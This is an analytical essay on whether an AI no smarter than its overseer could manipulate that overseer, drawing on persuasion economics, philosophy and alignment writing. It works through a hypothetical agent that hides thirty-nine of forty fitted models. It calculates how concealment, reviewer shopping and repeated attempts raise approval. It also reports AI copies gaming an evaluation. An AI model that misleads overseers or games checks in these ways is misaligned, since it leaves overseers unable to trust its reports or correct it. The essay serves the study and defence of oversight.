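# Can an AI that is not superhuman manipulate its human overseers, and how could they tell?

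## What counts as manipulating an overseer, and what "not superhuman" means

Human oversight of AI means keeping a person, the overseer, in a position to approve, correct, rate or stop what an AI system does. Much of what the overseer knows about the work comes from the system that did it, so the system can influence the decisions that are supposed to control it. Much of the worry about this concerns future systems far more intelligent than people, but a nearer-term case is a system no more capable than its overseer.

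Suppose a chain of shops has tried a discount scheme in some branches and wants to know whether it raised sales. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, receives the sales records. It cleans the data, picks the branches to compare, fits the statistical models and writes a report recommending the scheme for every branch. A human analyst reads the report and approves it. She might approve it for several different reasons.

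The agent may have persuaded her fairly. It proposed leaving out January because a fault in the tills had duplicated that month's records. It showed her the duplicates, and she checked a few and agreed. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by any communication, fair or unfair. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls the fair kind rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the other person examines it.

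Suppose an agent fits forty models, finds two in which a discount seems to work, and reports one of them to the analyst overseeing it without mentioning the rest. This is manipulation, meaning persuasion that works by misleading someone or bypassing their judgement, and that they would object to if they saw it. It is also deception, which means causing a false belief in order to gain something from it, even though everything in the report is true. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Manipulation doesn't always involve deception, though. If the agent reopens the same argument each time the analyst chooses differently, until she is worn down and gives in, it has manipulated her without giving her a false belief.

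The report may also simply be wrong. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI analysts wrote confident reports of results they had made up entirely, and others repeated published findings from their training data without analysing the dataset they were given. A person who signs such a report has a false belief and may be harmed by it, but an honest error of this sort isn't made to achieve anything.

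Last, she may have signed without checking. Deference is adopting another's view without checking it, whether or not anyone tried to make that happen. Deference and persuasion are hard to tell apart after the fact. This was the case in a trial that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran with professional analysts (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). The analysts' AI agents argued honestly for an assigned lean, which is the option, chosen at random, that experimenters secretly tell an AI adviser to favour.

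### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The word "manipulation" normally implies intent, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can manipulate. On the philosopher Robert Noggle's influential account, manipulation is an attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the standards that apply to them, as when a belief is false or a fear is out of proportion. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot attempt anything in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) says that defenders of Noggle's account can either deny that such systems manipulate, or say that they manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence.

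There is a decent argument for keeping intention in the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that is still trying actions more or less at random during training and once, by chance, does something covert and harmful that its training rewards. A definition without intention would count this as manipulation, which seems too lax because the system doesn't do it consistently and may never do it again.

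Other accounts of manipulation require less of the manipulator. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim at getting someone to do something and to be reckless about the means, and need not be aware of having that aim. Small children manipulate their parents well before they can form the elaborate plans that some theories demand. Software can also manipulate without anyone having planned it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which a program shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and keeps the version that sells most. That version may well be one that keeps customers stuck by making it exhausting to cancel a subscription, even though nobody set out to trick them.

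Definitions written for machines therefore replace intention with other criteria. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton and colleagues, counts a system's influence as manipulation if the human's response benefits the system and one of three things happened to the human: the system bypassed their deliberation, put them in a faulty state of mind, or pressured them with a penalty for refusing. Kenton and colleagues concede that this may be too broad, since a story that plays on the reader's emotions could qualify. Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference, under which influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. To apply this to a machine, one can replace "aim" with "function" and ask what the output is there to do.

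Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters tend to approve of an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, training will favour the tone. An incentive doesn't show that the system acts on it, so they also define intent in a way that makes no claim about minds. A system has intent if it behaves as if it were working out how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts in a way that preserves its influence. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure intent, and that some of the formal definitions require knowing a system's goals and its internal picture of the world, which can't be inspected in a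 language model.

Klenk's criterion seems too strict here. A model trained on approval ratings produces answers that win approval, and a strict reading would count all of them as manipulative, including those that win approval by giving good reasons. Looking only at effects is too broad, because it doesn't separate honest errors from manipulation. An overseer most needs to know whether the behavior will recur and whether it will change when she changes her checks. A random mistake won't adapt to her checks, but a habit that training rewarded may well recur, and a model following a plan can adapt while she watches.

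From here on, manipulation has the meaning given above and does not require conscious intention. "Works by" means that the misleading or bypassing must be part of why the system produces the output, either because the system is pursuing a goal that way or because its training or instructions favoured outputs that work that way. "In order to gain something" in the definition of deception should be read the same way. Made-up results are an error if nothing favoured them, but they are closer to manipulation if the model produces them because raters used to reward confident tables. The analyst could not tell from the report alone which she had.

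The definition includes a clause about what the person would object to because an older, simpler test, whether the influence is hidden, misses some cases. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers, and Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably required. But the analyst worn down by repetition knows what the agent is doing, and Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies for buyers who know the trick. Skipping deliberation is not a reliable sign of manipulation either, since people accept a reliable colleague's word every day without reasoning it through. Asking what the overseer would object to handles these cases better, though the question is hypothetical and she may not be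 able to answer it with confidence. Some cases will stay unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as unsettled, so it discusses other persuasion alongside manipulation.

### Two gaps, and some advantages that are not intelligence

Calling a system smarter than its overseer can mean that it is more capable or that it knows more. The capability gap is how far the system's general ability exceeds the overseer's, and it can be zero or negative. In games and game-like experiments, researchers can express this gap as a difference in Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will beat the other. The information gap is what the system knows about the case or the domain that the overseer does not, whatever their general abilities.

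The gaps in skill and information can point in opposite directions. The analyst may be a much better statistician than the agent and still not know that it fitted forty models. The information gap covers both the case, meaning what the agent did and what it left out, and the field. An analyst who has worked in retail for years has a domain model, meaning she knows the field well enough to predict what an honest, competent adviser would say. She might find it odd that the agent compared city branches with village ones. A newcomer has only the report. Neither of them has the ground truth, the independently known right answer against which to score the judgement, since they wouldn't need the analysis if they did.

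Overseers can narrow the information gap without narrowing the capability gap. After its pilot runs produced made-up results, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* used a second AI to audit each run from the full transcript, including the code and intermediate outputs, because only that record could show whether the reported numbers matched the computed ones. Ordinary review starts from the finished analysis. As *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) explains, a reviewer can establish that an analysis is valid given the choices behind it, but often cannot establish whether somebody picked those choices out of many because they gave the preferred result.

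Trying many models takes no great intelligence, and each additional model makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose the discount has no effect and each model has a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck. Forty independent models then have a chance of 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%, of producing at least one success to report. Models fitted to the same sales records give correlated results, so the true chance would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of models. A dishonest human consultant could do the same thing but would need days or weeks, while an agent can do it quickly and at little cost.

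The agent's speed and the amount of text it produces also work against the analyst. If it delivers eighty pages at noon and the meeting is at three, she will read only some of them, and the agent's layout will influence which. Patience is another advantage, because software doesn't tire as fast as its reader, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that manipulation can work by wearing down a person's resistance until they act against their considered values. Perhaps the largest advantage, which a mediocre agent has as much as a brilliant one, is having done the work. The agent chose the comparisons, wrote the summary and decided what counted as a detail.

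### What "not superhuman" means

Ability isn't a single quantity, so we can't compare a system with its overseer by subtracting one score from another. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports on an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working on their own, far outperformed human researchers and came close to a perfect score in five days. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The copies had also tried repeatedly to game the evaluation, and Anthropic says the task was unusually well suited to automation. The copies were superhuman on the measured task, but this result doesn't show that they were superhuman at the job the task stood for.

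Calling a system "not superhuman" therefore requires saying at which skill and compared with whom. For the question of manipulation, a system counts as not superhuman here if it has no clear lead over its particular overseer in general ability and its persuasive ability is within the human range. It may still be much better than the overseer at writing code or recalling papers.

Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, proposed a rough scale for persuasion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). The lowest tier is the median human. Next is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating, and then the human peak, for which Linch's examples include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. Superhuman persuasion means being meaningfully better than the human peak on several important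 dimensions. Linch stresses in a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), that this does not require hypnosis or a string of words that hijacks the brain. Linch uses "persuasion" to include lies, selective truths, relationship-building and mass movements, as well as slanted presentation that comes from a model's training without any plan behind it.

In the later essay, Linch rates the persuasion skills of mid-2026 AIs between the professional and peak human levels in the laboratory, and between the median human and professional levels in the real world. The laboratory studies mostly measure how far one text conversation shifts an attitude, and the systems do extremely well at that. The lower rating covers everything else Linch counts as persuasion, and Linch infers it from adoption. If AIs were as good as professionals at most of the work, Linch would expect industries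 that depend on persuasion to have adopted them as eagerly as programmers have, and as far as Linch can tell they have not. Linch calls this view fairly conservative and thinks most researchers who run the experiments would rate the systems higher.

The inference from uptake is weak, since firms can be slow to adopt tools that work. It is also unclear which placement fits an overseer. Like a laboratory subject, the analyst reads text from an AI, often in one sitting. But her job is to doubt what she reads, and she can ask for the code. Both placements are within the human range, which includes people who change minds for a living.

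An AI can manipulate an overseer successfully with a fairly modest effect. A short post called *Hacking humans* separates three things people mean by an AI hacking a person: getting one action out of them, changing their values, or destroying their independence altogether. The agent in the example needs only one action, the analyst's signature. The manipulation succeeds only if her decision differs from the one she would otherwise have made. If she had already decided to approve the scheme, the selective report changed nothing, although Akbulut and colleagues would still count the attempt as a harm in itself, a "process harm", because it tried to subvert her reasoning. The changed decision must also leave her or the people she acts for worse off. Here, the chain pays for discounts that bring in no extra sales.

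She must also not notice the manipulation until it is too late to matter, which may be only a few days. If she finds the other thirty-nine models on Tuesday, the manipulation has failed if the chain commits its money on Friday, but succeeded if it already did so on Monday.

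## What theory says a manipulator needs, and why intelligence does not guarantee it

Economists have modeled how an adviser can steer another person's decision by controlling what that person learns. The standard models include what each side knows, what each side wants and what the adviser can prove, but they have no term for intelligence. They are therefore useful for studying how much a manipulator gains from the information gap alone.

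### The prosecutor and the judge

The best-known example is in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness), but he must by law report the full outcome honestly.

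If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get a guilty report. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she knows that only half of the guilty reports are correct. Half is just enough for her to convict, so the prosecutor wins 60 cases out of 100, even though both of them know that only 30 defendants are guilty.

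The judge reasons correctly and allows for the fact that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. He gains because she can only convict or acquit. Evidence of innocence doesn't hurt him in cases where she would have acquitted anyway, so he lets the investigation prove innocence in 40 cases, which leaves the evidence in the other 60 just strong enough to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser can generally gain this way if the listener wouldn't do what he wants by default and a slight change in her beliefs wouldn't change her action. Decisions to approve or reject a piece of work often meet both conditions.

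The prosecutor needs some arithmetic and control over which tests are run, but he doesn't need to be cleverer than the judge. Likewise, an AI agent that chooses its own analyses doesn't need to be cleverer than its overseers.

The same model limits how often he can get a conviction. A report can move the judge's belief up or down from 0.3, but her average belief over all the reports she might get must equal 0.3. If the average were higher, she could predict that she would become more convinced, so she should be more convinced already. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. Let *c* be the probability of a conviction. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, and otherwise her belief is at least 0, so the average is at least 0.5 × *c*. Since the average is 0.3, *c* is at most 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

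No prosecutor, however brilliant, can win convictions in more than 60% of cases, and a mediocre one who knows the best strategy can reach that limit. If the judge starts with a belief *p* that the defendant is guilty and convicts only at a threshold *t* above *p*, the maximum conviction rate is *p*/*t*. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the maximum to 33%, barely above the 30% that full disclosure would give, but the judge will then also reject sound cases whose honest evidence falls a little short. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that their prosecutor does at least as well as he could under any other rules of communication, including rules that let him lie, so the same limit applies under those rules.

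The agent would lose this advantage if the decision were graded instead of a choice between approving and rejecting. Suppose the chain of shops extended its discount scheme to a share of branches equal to the analyst's probability that the scheme works. That probability averages 0.3 whatever the agent chooses to test, so the scheme would reach 30% of branches on average, and an agent that wanted it in every branch would gain nothing by slanting the investigation.

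The prosecutor may not have manipulated the judge. Nobody misled her, and she is right in 70 cases out of 100 (30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals), the same as if she had acquitted everyone. She is worse off only compared with a full investigation, which would have made her right every time. A rational listener can always ignore an adviser, so advice can't leave her worse off on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion does systematically harm people in practice, limited rationality may be part of the reason.

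When the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a weak check of her own is worth having. Suppose she has a test that clears half of innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. If the prosecutor doesn't know about it, the test clears 15 of the 30 innocent people he reported as guilty, and convictions fall to 45. If he does know, he can loosen his investigation until it reports 60 of the 70 innocent people as guilty. Her test then clears 30 of them, which brings convictions back to 60. Kolotilin (2011) studied listeners with private information and found that a better-informed listener may even be easier to influence. A strong test protects her better. If hers cleared 80% of innocent defendants, the prosecutor would get only 44 convictions even if he reported everybody as guilty. An overseer with weak checks therefore has good reason to keep them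 secret.

### When the adviser can only talk

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on a report the judge can rely on. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic models of communication into those in which people can withhold information but not lie, and "cheap talk" models, in which they can say anything without penalty. If the prosecutor could only assert guilt, without proof, he would do so every time. The judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone, so the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

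An adviser whose interests partly match the listener's can still convey some information. Suppose the best discount for the chain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The agent knows the figure and the analyst doesn't, but she knows the agent always prefers a discount two points too high. It can't credibly give her an exact number. If the best discount was 7% and she took the agent's numbers at face value, it would report 9%. If she subtracted two points to correct for this, it would report 11%.

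A vague message works better, such as one that reports only whether the best discount is above or below 6%. The analyst then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 3% for "below" and 13% for "above". An agent that knows the answer is 5% would like 7%, which is closer to 3% than to 13%, so it has no reason to lie. If the answer is 7%, it would like 9%, which is closer to 13%, so it again has no reason to lie. If the agent's lean is five points or more, no dividing line works and the analyst learns nothing.

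Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that this is the general pattern. The better-informed side in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. If the two sides settle on the most informative arrangement available, the listener does better the closer their preferences are. Eloquence has no role, because the listener discounts words according to what the speaker is known to want. However, Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, found that in the same model the listener's actions are more spread out when the sender is better informed. So a wider information gap can give an adviser more influence, though in this case the listener has good reason to grant it.

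Theoretical models in which an adviser can withhold information but not lie favour a sceptical overseer. If an agent could show how many statistical models it fitted but doesn't, an analyst who knows the agent's goal and knows that she could ask for the number should assume that it would weaken the agent's case.

### When the adviser's aims are hidden

The listener in all of these models is rational and knows what the adviser wants. The judge also knows exactly how the prosecutor's investigation works. Few overseers of AI systems are in that position. Tadepalli, an economist new to AI alignment, asked in the LessWrong post *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022) whether the prosecutor model could help with learning from a persuasive AI. The two replies were doubtful. Charlie Steiner pointed out that a real AI might get the judge to do something other than update rationally. Eric Neyman thought the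 harder problem was getting the AI to be truthful at all, which the model assumes. He also thought it would usually be impossible to list every possible state of the world in advance.

An agent that hides its process can exceed the ceiling even if the overseer reasons perfectly. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example, whose agent fitted forty models and reported a favourable one, gives the scheme a 30% chance of working and will approve it at 50%. She thinks the agent ran one analysis, with a 90% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of showing one by luck. A favourable report should then raise her belief to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%. But with forty independent tries, the agent is almost certain to find a favourable result if the scheme works, and has an 87% chance of finding one if it doesn't, as calculated earlier. It can therefore give her a favourable report 91%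 of the time, and she will approve the scheme each time, although her belief should be only about 33% given the forty tries.

The agent wins approval 91% of the time, while an adviser with an open process could win it at most 60% of the time. Her beliefs no longer average 0.3, because she is wrong about how the report was produced. She would probably have asked how many models the agent tried if she had known it wanted the scheme approved. Much of the damage from hidden aims comes from giving her no reason to ask such questions.

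She may also know that some advisers are dishonest without knowing which. Suppose a judge deals with honest investigators, who always report the truth, and partisans, who always report guilt. If at least 4/7 of them (57%) are honest, a guilty report is right at least half the time and she should convict on it. Across all investigators, she convicts in at most 60% of cases, as the ceiling requires. But each partisan gets a conviction in every case, because the honest investigators make guilty reports credible enough to act on. If the honest share drops below 57%, she should stop convicting on the basis of a report alone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a related problem, in which listeners discount a report because the sender may have been able to influence it, and reports from weaker institutions are less persuasive.

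A manipulative AI system may well be in the same position as the partisan investigator. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, so it is wrong to picture the AI as a salesman. The main question, according to the paper, is whether people notice when something is off and care enough to pursue it. The partisan investigator makes no sales pitch either, and files the same form as his honest colleagues.

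### Why a large lead may not be enough

The ceiling doesn't protect an overseer who misunderstands the process or reasons badly, so a cleverer system could in principle do much better against her. But there are several reasons to doubt that a big enough lead in intelligence guarantees success.

One reason intelligence does not guarantee skill at manipulation is that persuasive skill may run out of room to improve. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a good human player already can't lose. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in general but thinks the question is open for the tasks that matter. In one future Grace describes, people can't be manipulated very far beyond what humans have already tried.

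Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", or error due to inherent randomness, and that humans already perform close to that limit. They include persuasion among these tasks and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are unimpressed by tests in which subjects lose nothing by agreeing, or give up a £20 bonus that goes to charity, since people give to charity anyway.

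*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says that events are already falsifying this prediction. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. A newer study, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, looks stronger. Across 18,978 conversations, AI systems beat expert humans at changing people's minds on policy and changing how much they might give to charity. These results count against the idea that humans are near the limit of persuasion in general. They don't settle the narrower prediction, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interest, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to charity as a test. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. Those would be relevant, but individual cases can't show that an AI persuades better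 than a trained human would.

Even if the narrower prediction is right, it gives an overseer little comfort, because people may well be hard to talk into harming themselves and still be fairly easy to talk into approving something that harms their employer. The analyst who approves a useless discount scheme loses nothing herself, and signing saves her time. The chain loses money, perhaps months later.

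A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, gives an evolutionary reason to expect little room for improvement on human persuasion. Persuading others has long helped people to reproduce, so evolution has probably optimised the human mind for it far more than for mathematics. The commenter partly retracts this because language models are already somewhat persuasive. The argument also seems to apply to resisting persuasion, but it is less reassuring there because our ancestors practised against other people, who talked at human speed.

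People may also be too unpredictable to steer. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even much more precise measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days. They note that weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, and if human behaviour is chaotic too, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how someone will respond. They say that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is chaotic.

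This is a decent argument against a plan that needs a particular person to do a particular thing three months from now. It is much weaker when the aim is to get one signature this afternoon. A manipulator doesn't have to predict someone's thoughts if it knows what is likely to work and can adjust as the conversation goes on, so that it can still influence the outcome.

People can also refuse to be persuaded by arguments. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes books by cranks who rewrite ancient history. He lacked the knowledge to judge their arguments, so he chose to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone insists on making the case to him, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. Eloquence does not work on a person who does this consistently. The AI-box role-plays test this kind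 of refusal by having one person play a confined AI and try to talk another into releasing it.

An overseer who rejects everything she can't evaluate will also reject good work, just as the judge who acquits everyone lets 30 guilty people go. That is tolerable if doing nothing does little harm. But she still has to trust somebody, as Alexander trusts the professors. If she comes to trust an AI in that way, her refusal to hear arguments will keep anyone else from persuading her that the AI is wrong.

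Rivals can counter a manipulator's arguments. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally good virtual defence attorneys, with much the same outcome as before, and people soon becoming more resistant to better advertisements. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a similar argument from a friend of its author, that society adapts to new tricks and, unlike software, can push back. In the courtroom model, a defence lawyer who could bring out the whole truth would cut convictions from 60 to 30.

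This should work better in public debates than in oversight, where a rival would need the agent's logs to contradict it. The rival also has to be about as capable as the agent. A tired human reviewer and a fast AI are not evenly matched in the way Grace describes, and a second copy of the same model may share the first copy's bias.

Finally, being good at reasoning is different from understanding the person you want to manipulate. In *Superintelligence*, a talk on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study feline motivation for his whole career and still fail to persuade the cat. Cegłowski concludes that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, an AI might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

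The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that humans, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, which makes it possible to persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone. This seems right, since the analyst's colleagues talk her into things every week. Language models have the further advantage of having learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

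A weaker version of Cegłowski's point holds. An adviser can understand people in general without knowing what this overseer already believes, how sure she needs to be or what she will check. The prosecutor's scheme works because he knows that the judge convicts when her probability of guilt reaches 0.5. If her real threshold is 0.6, his guilty reports fall short of it and he gets no convictions. If he thinks 0.5 and 0.6 are equally likely, he does best to design for 0.6, which guarantees convictions in 50% of cases, whereas designing for 0.5 gives him an even chance of 60% or none. Such knowledge about the overseer is part of the information gap, and a mediocre assistant that has worked with the analyst for a year may have more of it than a brilliant one that met her this morning.

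### Chess, weak targets and repeated attempts

*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers the claim that humans are near the limit with the history of chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0 and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch in 1997. For years afterwards he argued that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but by around 2013 the human no longer helped.

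Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because machines win there through speed, which doesn't matter in most areas. The reply cites protein structure prediction as a counterexample. Humans had plateaued at about 40% accuracy, though not for lack of speed, and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Confident statements about human limits therefore have a poor record, so the prediction about persuasion deserves some suspicion.

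Chess is a poor model of persuasion, though. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games with a clear result at the end of each. A chess player also has to keep moving, while an overseer can stop, wait a day or ask for the code. In Elo terms, a lead of 400 points predicts about 91% of the available points and a lead of 800 about 99%, so a large enough lead makes victory nearly certain. The prosecutor's success stays at 60% whatever his lead. Real oversight is probably somewhere between these two cases. We can't calculate where, but experiments with models of different sizes can measure whether the returns to capability are flattening.

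Another reply is that a manipulator doesn't need to persuade everyone. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could back many human proxies and put more effort into those who make progress. As evidence that some adults are easy to sway, it cites people with "AI psychosis", who already act on behalf of chatbots in ways that damage their own lives.

Most overseers don't volunteer, and an agent usually can't choose who reviews its work. How much the weakest reviewer matters depends on how approval is organised. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of falling for a misleading report. If any one of them can approve it, the report gets through 41% of the time. If all five must approve it, it gets through once in 100,000 times. The second figure is far too optimistic, because reviewers who read the same report will tend to miss the same things,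 but requiring all five to approve is still safer. If an agent can resubmit rejected work to a different reviewer, it can search for the weakest one.

The strongest reply is that a manipulator can keep trying. MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side, and gives the example of rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a similar point about Lenin, who failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one.

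Even a poor manipulator is likely to succeed at least once if it gets enough independent attempts. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

Now suppose that each attempt also has a 10% chance of being reported, and that a report ends the campaign because someone shuts the agent down or takes it off the job. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, a 10% chance of a report and an 88% chance of leading to nothing. Attempts that lead to nothing only postpone the result, so the chance that a success comes before a report is 2/12, or about 17%. The campaign lasts a little over eight attempts on average, and the agent almost never makes all hundred.

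If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and is reported with probability *r*, the agent's long-run chance of succeeding before it is reported is *s*/(*s* + *r*). With a 2% success rate and a 10% report rate, that chance is 17%. Doubling the success rate to 4% raises it to 29%, and so does halving the report rate to 5%. The manipulator gains as much from halving how often it is reported as from doubling how often it convinces. If the organisation dismisses the first two reports as glitches and acts only on the third, the agent's chance at the original rates rises from 17% to 42%.

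The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If they aren't, the true chance of success could be higher or lower. A 2% success rate might mean that 2% of overseers fall for the trick every time and the rest never do. A hundred attempts on one overseer would then have only a 2% chance of succeeding, while one attempt on each of a hundred overseers would still have an 87% chance of at least one success. An agent would do better than the formula predicts if it learned from its failures, and worse if the overseer learned from them.

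If a hundred copies of a model each make one attempt on a different overseer, and a report removes only the copy that made the attempt, reporting comes too late to help and the chance of at least one success is back at 87%. The chance falls to 17% only if the copies make their attempts one after another and the first report stops all of them. That requires organisations to share reports quickly and overseers to recognise one attempt in ten as manipulation. If overseers reported 1% of attempts instead of 10%, the agent's long-run chance of success would be two in three.

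## Why detecting manipulation takes knowledge of the domain

To recognise manipulation, an overseer needs some idea of what an honest adviser would have said. Suppose an adviser must recommend option A or option B in a series of cases, and recommends A ten times in a row. An adviser that pushes A whatever the facts is certain to produce this record. An honest and competent one would produce it only if A was right every time, and the chance of that depends on how often A is right in such cases.

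How strongly ten straight recommendations of A suggest manipulation depends on what the overseer knows about how often A is right. If she knows that A is right half the time, and the cases are independent, an honest adviser would recommend A ten times in a row with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The record then favours "always pushes A" over "honest" by 1,024 to 1. If she can't rule out that A is right 95% of the time, an honest adviser could produce the same record with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the ratio could be as low as 1.7 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

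The ratio multiplies her starting odds. If she thought that one adviser in a thousand always pushes A, a ratio of 1,024 to 1 brings her to about even odds, while 1.7 to 1 brings her to about one in 600. Partial ignorance weakens the evidence nearly as much as complete ignorance. If she thinks A is equally likely to be right 50% or 95% of the time, the ratio is only about 3.3 to 1.

Knowing about individual cases helps an overseer more than knowing the overall rate. Suppose an AI adviser recommends A over B in all ten cases she reviews. If she knows only that A is right half the time, she would expect an honest adviser to do this about once in a thousand times. If she can identify three cases in which a competent adviser would have recommended B with 90% probability, those three alone give her about equally strong evidence, because an honest adviser would recommend A in all three only once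 in a thousand times.

A more restrained manipulator is much harder to catch. Suppose it recommends A whenever A is right and in a fifth of the cases where B is right. It then recommends A 60% of the time instead of 50%, and an overseer who knows the true rate would need roughly 340 cases, on average, to reach 1,024 to 1. If she knows only that A is right somewhere between 50% and 60% of the time, no number of recommendations can show her whether it is manipulating her, because an honest adviser would recommend A equally often in a field where A is right 60% of the time.

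Even the overwhelming ratio is evidence only against the adviser being both honest and competent. An honest adviser would make the same ten recommendations if a faulty data feed made A look best every time.

### Informed oversight

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a closely related difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to score an agent's work, but the agent knows things about the work that she doesn't. In his plagiarism example, which *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* discusses, the agent must write an original critical analysis using material from a library. An overseer who hasn't read the books can't tell an original analysis from a copied one.

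The judge may be a far better critic than the agent and still miss the copying, because the agent knows which book it copied from, while she would have to search the whole library. Arbital's *Informed oversight* makes the general point that overseeing an agent can be hard even for a smarter overseer. It says the judge's score must be an "efficient estimate" of the work's true value relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict when her score will be too high. An agent that plagiarizes can predict this because it knows the essay is copied.

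A judge whose scores are right on average can still reward copying. Suppose an original essay deserves an 8 and looks like an 8, while a copied one deserves a 0 but looks like a 9. The judge knows that a tenth of the essays are copied, so she takes 10% off every score. Originals now get 7.2 and copies get 8.1. Her scores are about right on average, but students still get a higher score by copying than by writing their own essays.

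She could ask to see how the agent worked. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* points out that if she could see the agent's thought processes, she could use all the information it has, but she would have to understand something about how its mind is built. A log of the books it opened would be easier to read, but it wouldn't help if the agent had memorised the text during training.

*Improbable Oversight* proposes making up for a small chance of detection with a proportionally larger penalty. If the judge compares each essay with one book chosen at random from 10,000, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching an essay copied from a single book, so the penalty must be more than 10,000 times what the agent gains by copying. In theory, this removes the incentive to copy without requiring the judge to know the books. But an agent in training would have to copy about 10,000 essays, on average,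 before it was first penalized, and until then it would see only gains from copying. The judge must also know what to forbid. She can look for copied passages because she knows what plagiarism is, but a newcomer to statistics might not know to look for someone fitting forty models and reporting only one.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

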